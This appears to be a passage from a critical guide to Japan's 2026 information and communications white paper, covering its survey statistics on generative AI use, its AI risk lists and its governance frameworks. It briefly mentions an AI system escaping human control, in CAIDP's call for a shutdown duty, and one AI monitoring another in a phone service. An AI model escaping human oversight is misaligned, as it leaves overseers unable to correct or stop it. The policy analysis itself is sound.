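The survey also covered only people working for companies with at least ten employees that had begun to digitalise by 2025. The contractor screened a larger group to find them. 総務省 reports that about half of the 4,855 people in Japan who could answer worked for companies that had not begun to digitalise. The share was about 25 percent for large companies and 70 percent for smaller ones. In the other three countries, the overall share was between 7.5 and 17 percent.

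This filter makes Japan look better in the comparison because it removes half of the Japanese companies but few of those in the other countries. If companies that haven't started to digitalise have no policy of using generative AI, then about 55 percent of large Japanese companies have such a policy, and only about 17 percent of smaller ones do. These rough estimates suggest that Japan's smaller companies are much further behind than the published figures show.

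### Why 46.8, 55.2 and 86.4 percent don't form a trend

The three latest editions each give a headline figure for companies that use generative AI, but the figures are not directly comparable because the ministry changed what it counted. If that change is ignored, they suggest slow growth followed by a jump of 31 points in one year.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
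| Japan | 46.8% | 55.2% | 86.4% |
| United States | 84.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Germany | 72.7% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| What counts as use | In use for internal work, without trials | "In use at work" for at least one task | Any of three levels of use, including by individual employees |
| Respondents left out | Unclear | Those who didn't know their company's AI policy | Those who didn't know their company's AI policy |

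The figures for 2024 come from a news agency report, 時事通信's *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024). The 46.8 percent may not describe use in general, because it is very close to the 2025 edition's 47.3 percent for one task, help with emails, minutes and documents. 総務省 also warns that the method for estimating use by task changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Anyone citing the 46.8 percent should first check the title of the original chart.

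The respondents changed as well. In fiscal 2023, anyone on the panel who worked for a company with ten or more employees could take part, according to the annex. From fiscal 2024, respondents had to be managers who knew their company's strategy, at companies that had begun to digitalise.

The most important change between the 2025 and 2026 editions was in the answers managers could choose. In fiscal 2025 they could say that AI was now at the centre of a process, that a department used it for specific work, or that employees used it to speed up their own tasks. All three answers count towards the 86.4 percent, so a company where a few people draft emails with a chatbot is counted as a user, as is one that has redesigned its production around AI.

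Such definitions can change the rate by more than 20 points. 時事通信 reported that the Japanese rate in the 2024 edition was 46.8 percent without trials and about 70 percent with them. Some managers who would have chosen "trial" in an earlier survey may have chosen individual use in fiscal 2025.

Excluding managers who didn't know their company's policy has a smaller effect. In fiscal 2025, this exclusion removed 38 of the 515 Japanese respondents. If none of their companies used generative AI, the rate would be 80 percent. The same assumption would lower the previous year's rate from 55.2 percent to about 47 percent, because more managers didn't know the policy that year. The rise would still be over 30 points, so the exclusion can't explain it.

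The question about company policy is a better measure of change because its answer options stayed the same in the last two surveys. The share of Japanese respondents whose company had a policy of using generative AI rose from 42.7 percent in fiscal 2023 to 49.7 percent in fiscal 2024 and 68.9 percent in fiscal 2025. The mix of large and small companies was also similar each year. Adoption did speed up, but 19 points is a more believable measure of the last year's increase than 31 points.

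Other answers show that much of the use is shallow. The most common task in Japan was writing minutes and emails, at 71 percent, but half of that was employees using AI for their own work. Only 11 percent said that AI was at the centre of the process. In a separate question, 27.0 percent of Japanese managers said their company made no organised effort to change its work with generative AI, compared with 1.4 percent in the United States. The 86.4 percent is close to the American 90.9 percent only because very different kinds of use are counted equally.

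### What companies expect from AI

The contrast described earlier, between Japan's emphasis on efficiency and the other countries' emphasis on better products and services, is sharper for some countries than for others. Respondents could choose several effects:

| Expected effect, fiscal 2025 | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient work | 61.6% | 56.6% | 51.1% | 46.9% |
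| Better products and services | 32.2% | 59.9% | 54.4% | 65.7% |
| New business or innovation | 20.6% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 32.0% |

In managers' expectations in the United States and Germany, product quality leads efficiency by only about 3 points, which is too little to matter with 309 respondents. China is the only one of the three countries where managers clearly favor quality.

Japan's figure for better products is the more solid finding, because it is 22 to 34 percentage points below the other countries' figures. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) suggests that companies elsewhere have moved beyond using generative AI for internal tasks and put it into what they sell. However, Japanese managers were almost as hopeful about new business as American managers.

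## Checking what the white paper says about AI risks and governance

The ministry lists AI risks in several parts of the 2026 edition, and the lists differ. In the foreword, it names poor or biased training data, false output, heavy electricity use, security problems, harm to employment and over-dependence. The introduction to the special feature adds weaker critical thinking. Chapter 3, on problems and responses, examines only two risks in detail, effects on thinking and false information. Half of the chapter's eight pages are about governance and trustworthy AI.

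### How the list of risks has changed

The 2025 edition divided the problems into dependable digital infrastructure, new issues raised by AI, false information online, and cybersecurity. Its AI section covered how to balance risk management with innovation, and Japan's weak position in AI. The 2026 edition added a section on how AI affects memory and thinking, and dropped the sections on infrastructure and cybersecurity. Part II still covers cybersecurity, so this is mostly a change of theme. The 2023 feature had already discussed false information.

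In its survey for fiscal 2025, the ministry kept the ten risks from the year before and added the risk that recommendations and agreeable answers could bias people's judgement without their noticing.

For a fuller list, the ministry refers readers to a table in the annex to the AI Guidelines for Business. It repeats the guidelines' warning that the table is not exhaustive and includes hypothetical cases.

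Neither the introduction nor chapter 3 discusses people losing control of AI, AI agents acting against instructions, or misuse on a catastrophic scale. The survey comes closest, with questions about criminal use and about bad AI decisions that harm life or property. In the chapter on companies, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the practical example of a telephone service from Gen-AX, a SoftBank subsidiary, in which one AI talks to customers while another monitors and controls what the first says and does.

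Part II has its own sections on cybersecurity and language models, so claiming that the whole volume ignores these dangers would first require searching the full PDF for terms such as 制御不能 (out of control), 暴走 (running out of control), AIエージェント (AI agent) and 兵器 (weapons).

### Two studies on AI and thinking

The ministry cites one study that found benefits from AI and one that found harm. In the first, Michael Gindert and colleagues at the University of Regensburg (2024) gave students two tasks. Some students used a purpose-built AI tool and others worked without AI. According to the ministry, experts from several fields helped judge the results. The students who used AI produced better ideas in less time, and were more satisfied and more involved in the work.

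The negative study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, including researchers at the MIT Media Lab. Three groups wrote essays, one using a large language model, one a search engine, and one no tools. After three sessions, people from the language model group wrote an essay without tools, and people from the no-tools group wrote one with the model. The researchers recorded brain activity, had people and an AI system score the essays, and interviewed the writers.

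People who used the model from the start had weaker connections between brain regions. They were also worse at quoting what they had just written and felt less ownership of the essay. Those who began without tools and later switched to the model remembered more, and a wide area of their brains became active again.

These findings are compatible because a person can produce better work while remembering less of it. The Regensburg team measured the quality of the ideas, while the MIT team also measured what the writers remembered. The MIT results also suggest that it matters whether people think for themselves before using AI. But the ministry gives no participant numbers or effect sizes for either study, so anyone citing them will need to consult the original papers. One study on each side is also not enough to show where most of the evidence points.

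The ministry also leaves the question open. It quotes Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan's Center for Global Communications, who thinks people may become less capable on their own but more capable together with AI.

### False information

Yamaguchi is also the only expert quoted in the section on false information. In the interview with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Yamaguchi argued that making fake pictures and videos used to take money or skill, and that generative AI has removed this barrier. Online advertising rewards whatever attracts views, so people have a reason to spread fakes in large numbers.

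Yamaguchi thinks some of the harm from fakes is indirect, because when any picture could be fake, people have to question everything they see and worry about being deceived. Yamaguchi wants the government to teach AI literacy to all age groups, and expects AI to take over much of the detection as fakes become too good for people to spot. That would require detection tools to be built into the services people already use.

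The argument is plausible, but the section has no figures on how much false content AI produces or how well detection works. Yamaguchi offered the link between AI and mass distribution as a likely explanation, so it should be cited as expert opinion.

### What people and companies worry about

In Japan, more people saw each of the ten repeated risks as a risk in fiscal 2025 than the year before. 総務省 suggests that awareness is spreading as more people use AI. However, the share answering "don't know" roughly halved, which would raise the figures even if nobody had become more worried. The last two columns of this table correct for that by leaving out the "don't know" answers:

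| Risk (Japan) | All, fiscal 2024 | All, fiscal 2025 | With an opinion, fiscal 2024 | With an opinion, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking realistic fakes for the real thing | 62.2% | 74.9% | 78% | 83% |
| Bad AI decisions that harm life or property | 61.7% | 73.2% | 78% | 82% |
| Criminal use of AI | 64.5% | 71.5% | 81% | 81% |
| Untrue answers | 62.2% | 69.3% | 79% | 78% |

Among people with an opinion, worry about fakes and harmful decisions rose, while worry about crime and untrue answers stayed about the same. Adding teenagers to the survey may also have affected the results.

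Fakes were the top concern in all four countries. Japan had the highest figure, followed by the United States at about 69 percent, Germany at 68 percent and China at 62 percent. But Japanese users of generative AI were the least likely to take precautions, with 24.6 percent taking none, compared with 12.1 percent in the United States and 2.1 percent in China. Only 11.1 percent in Japan said they understood the privacy policy and terms of the service they used.

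There is a similar gap in companies. Leaks of internal information were the most common worry among Japanese managers, at 46.4 percent, but far fewer said their company had stopped AI services from training on what staff enter:

| Company safeguard, fiscal 2025 | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide guidelines | 41.1% | 50.4% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| Expert review before launch | 26.1% | 52.5% | 38.1% | 59.0% |
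| Regular checks after launch | 29.1% | 45.7% | 42.2% | 51.9% |
| Inputs kept out of AI training | 19.9% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 47.8% |
| No measures, or none known | 16.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

Japanese companies are about as likely as German and Chinese ones to have written rules on AI, but less likely to check their AI products. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications thinks this is because companies abroad put more AI into products for customers, which need testing. That would explain why fewer Japanese companies check their products, but not why their protection of the data employees enter is weaker.

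### From the 2016 principles to the AI Act

The ministry presents Japan's AI policy as one continuous development over ten years, starting in April 2016, when Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, proposed eight principles for AI research at a G7 meeting in Takamatsu. The ministry lists them as transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability.

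In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for those who develop or run AI and five recommendations for governments. The Hiroshima AI Process, the AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Act came later. Neither the OECD principles nor the ten principles in the AI Guidelines for Business list "controllability" separately, although human control can still come under safety.

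Most of these documents are voluntary:

| Document | Who it is for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles (2019, revised 2024) | Governments and AI organisations | None |
| Hiroshima principles and code (2023) | Mainly developers of advanced AI | None |
| AI Guidelines for Business (2024, version 1.2 in 2026) | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | None |
| AI Act (2025) | Mostly the state; also businesses, researchers and the public | Law without penalties |
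| AI Basic Plan (December 2025) | Government | Cabinet decision under the AI Act |
| Guideline on appropriate AI (December 2025) | Everyone involved with AI | None |

The AI Act has 28 articles, and only Article 7 sets out what businesses must do. According to the One Asia Lawyers Group newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026), businesses must try to actively use AI and must cooperate with national and local government measures. The duty to cooperate is worded more strongly, but neither duty carries a penalty. Even a company that only uses a chatbot in its office counts as a business under the Act. The minister in charge told the Diet that the Act also covers foreign companies serving people in Japan.

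The AI Act has no penalties, but the government can still put pressure on companies. Under Article 16, it investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then gives guidance or advice. Press reports cited by the firm suggest that the government may name companies in some cases. Companies that use AI can also face legal risk because laws on personal data and copyright apply to it.

The December 2025 guideline gives more detail. It asks businesses to involve senior managers in oversight, explain where training data came from, work on ways to mark AI output, prepare for breakdowns, and consider the interests of data owners. The AI Guidelines for Business are more practical still. The communications and economy ministries' overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), advises companies to match their precautions to the size of the risk and provides checklists and examples.

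Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defends this approach by arguing that AI changes quickly and each field has different needs. Ministries can revise guidance faster than the Diet can change a law, and voluntary rules are less likely to discourage new products, but careless companies can ignore them. The Diet seems to have recognised this, since committees in both houses asked the government to consider binding rules in proportion to the risk if existing laws and guidance can't deal with new dangers.

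Neither the introduction nor chapter 3 of the ministry's white paper mentions the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which came into force in November 2025. Japan signed the convention in February 2025 but had not ratified it by August 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers Group.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The process is the part of this policy with the most outside evidence. The white paper's main account of it is in Part II, on page 215 of the 2025 edition and from page 232 of the 2026 edition. The timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, helps readers work out what each edition could have included:

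| Edition | New steps before publication |
|---|---|
| 2023 | G7 leaders start the process (May 2023) |
| 2024 | Principles and code of conduct (October 2023); full policy framework (December 2023); Friends Group (May 2024) |
| 2025 | OECD reporting framework and Partners' Community (February 2025); first company reports (April 2025) |
| 2026 | Friends Group action plan (March 2026); version 2.0 of the reporting framework (May 2026) |

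The principles and the code have the same 11 points. The principles state the aims, and the code describes how developers should meet them. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, protect their systems, help users recognise AI content, and invest in safety research. A version of the principles for everyone involved with AI adds a twelfth point, on responsible use. Chapter 3 of the white paper reproduces only this version, so readers need the code for the detailed commitments.

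Under the reporting framework, developers check their own work against the code and the OECD publishes their answers. The questionnaire has seven sections and 39 items, according to a June 2026 guide for new participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By 1 May 2026, 25 organisations had taken part. Nine were Japanese and seven were American, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. A South Korean preparatory school had also submitted a report. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had not taken part.

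Any quoted number of participants needs a date. CAIDP lists 17 organisations in the first group of reports on 22 April 2025, while One Asia Lawyers Group counts 19. The ministry gives 20 by June 2025. On 28 May 2026, version 2.0 replaced most of the free-text answers with a mix of multiple choice and text. By then, 57 organisations had announced that they would take part, but these were only promises, so the 57 shouldn't be added to the 25.

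In March 2026, the Friends Group, which is for governments that support the process, had 66 countries and regions. The Partners' Community, which is for companies, international bodies and civil society, had 38 organisations. Their work is also voluntary. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026) lists workshops, shared guidance and a study of how the reporting framework fits with national rules.

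CAIDP welcomed the first company reports as a meaningful step towards accountability. But in a June 2025 statement to the G7, it argued that voluntary commitments can't give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and called for enforceable laws. It also wanted a duty to shut down AI systems that escape human control. CAIDP later joined the Partners' Community, so its criticism comes from a supporter of the process.

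There is also a good case for the voluntary design. Countries with very different laws can support the same code, and companies can report without waiting for a treaty. Shared questions make it easier to compare developers. The reports could also save companies work, because the Diet committees asked the government to accept them for domestic reporting where possible.

So far the process has been more successful at attracting support than at producing evidence of results. In the published reports, companies describe what they do, and outsiders can check those descriptions. The number of reports is not evidence that the code has made any AI system safer.

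### Checking claims about the ministry's own work

The ministry helped write many of the policies that the white paper describes, but readers can check the footnotes to see which claims have outside support. For example, the white paper says that Japan led early international discussion of trustworthy AI and that the 2016 proposal contributed to the OECD principles. The footnotes to that passage cite only the ministry's own web pages. The proposal is documented, but evidence of how much it influenced the OECD needs to come from the OECD or other governments.

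Some statements in the government charts that the white paper reproduces are goals and should not be quoted as things Japan has achieved. One goal, in the outline of the AI Act, is to create a model for the world. Another, in the outline of the AI Basic Plan, is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

### Checking whether a policy is still current

The white paper can go out of date quickly, as its coverage of the AI Basic Plan shows. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) describes the "current" plan, from December 2025, as having four principles, but the chart just below the text shows three. The additional principle is "challenge and learning", which One Asia Lawyers Group says was added in the second plan in July 2026.

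There is a second plan. The Cabinet Office's website has a provisional English translation, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July. MLex reported in *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) that the cabinet approved the plan that day. The white paper came out ten days later, but the layout stamp on its introduction is from 1 July. The ministry probably took the fourth principle from the draft plan, which the government had released in June, and kept the old chart.

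The new plan also changes the policy itself by promoting AI agents and aiming to avoid dependence on particular suppliers or countries. The government also promises to keep reviewing the AI Act and to use its investigative powers under Article 16 more flexibly. Jiji Press, in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), reported that the draft highlighted cyberattacks using AI, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Chapter 3 of the white paper doesn't discuss such attacks.

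The access dates in the footnotes are a quick way to spot this kind of problem. The ministry last consulted the Cabinet Office's page about the plan on 8 April 2026, more than three months before the white paper appeared. The government intends to revise the plan every year for now, so citing "the December 2025 plan" or "the July 2026 plan" is safer than citing "the current plan".
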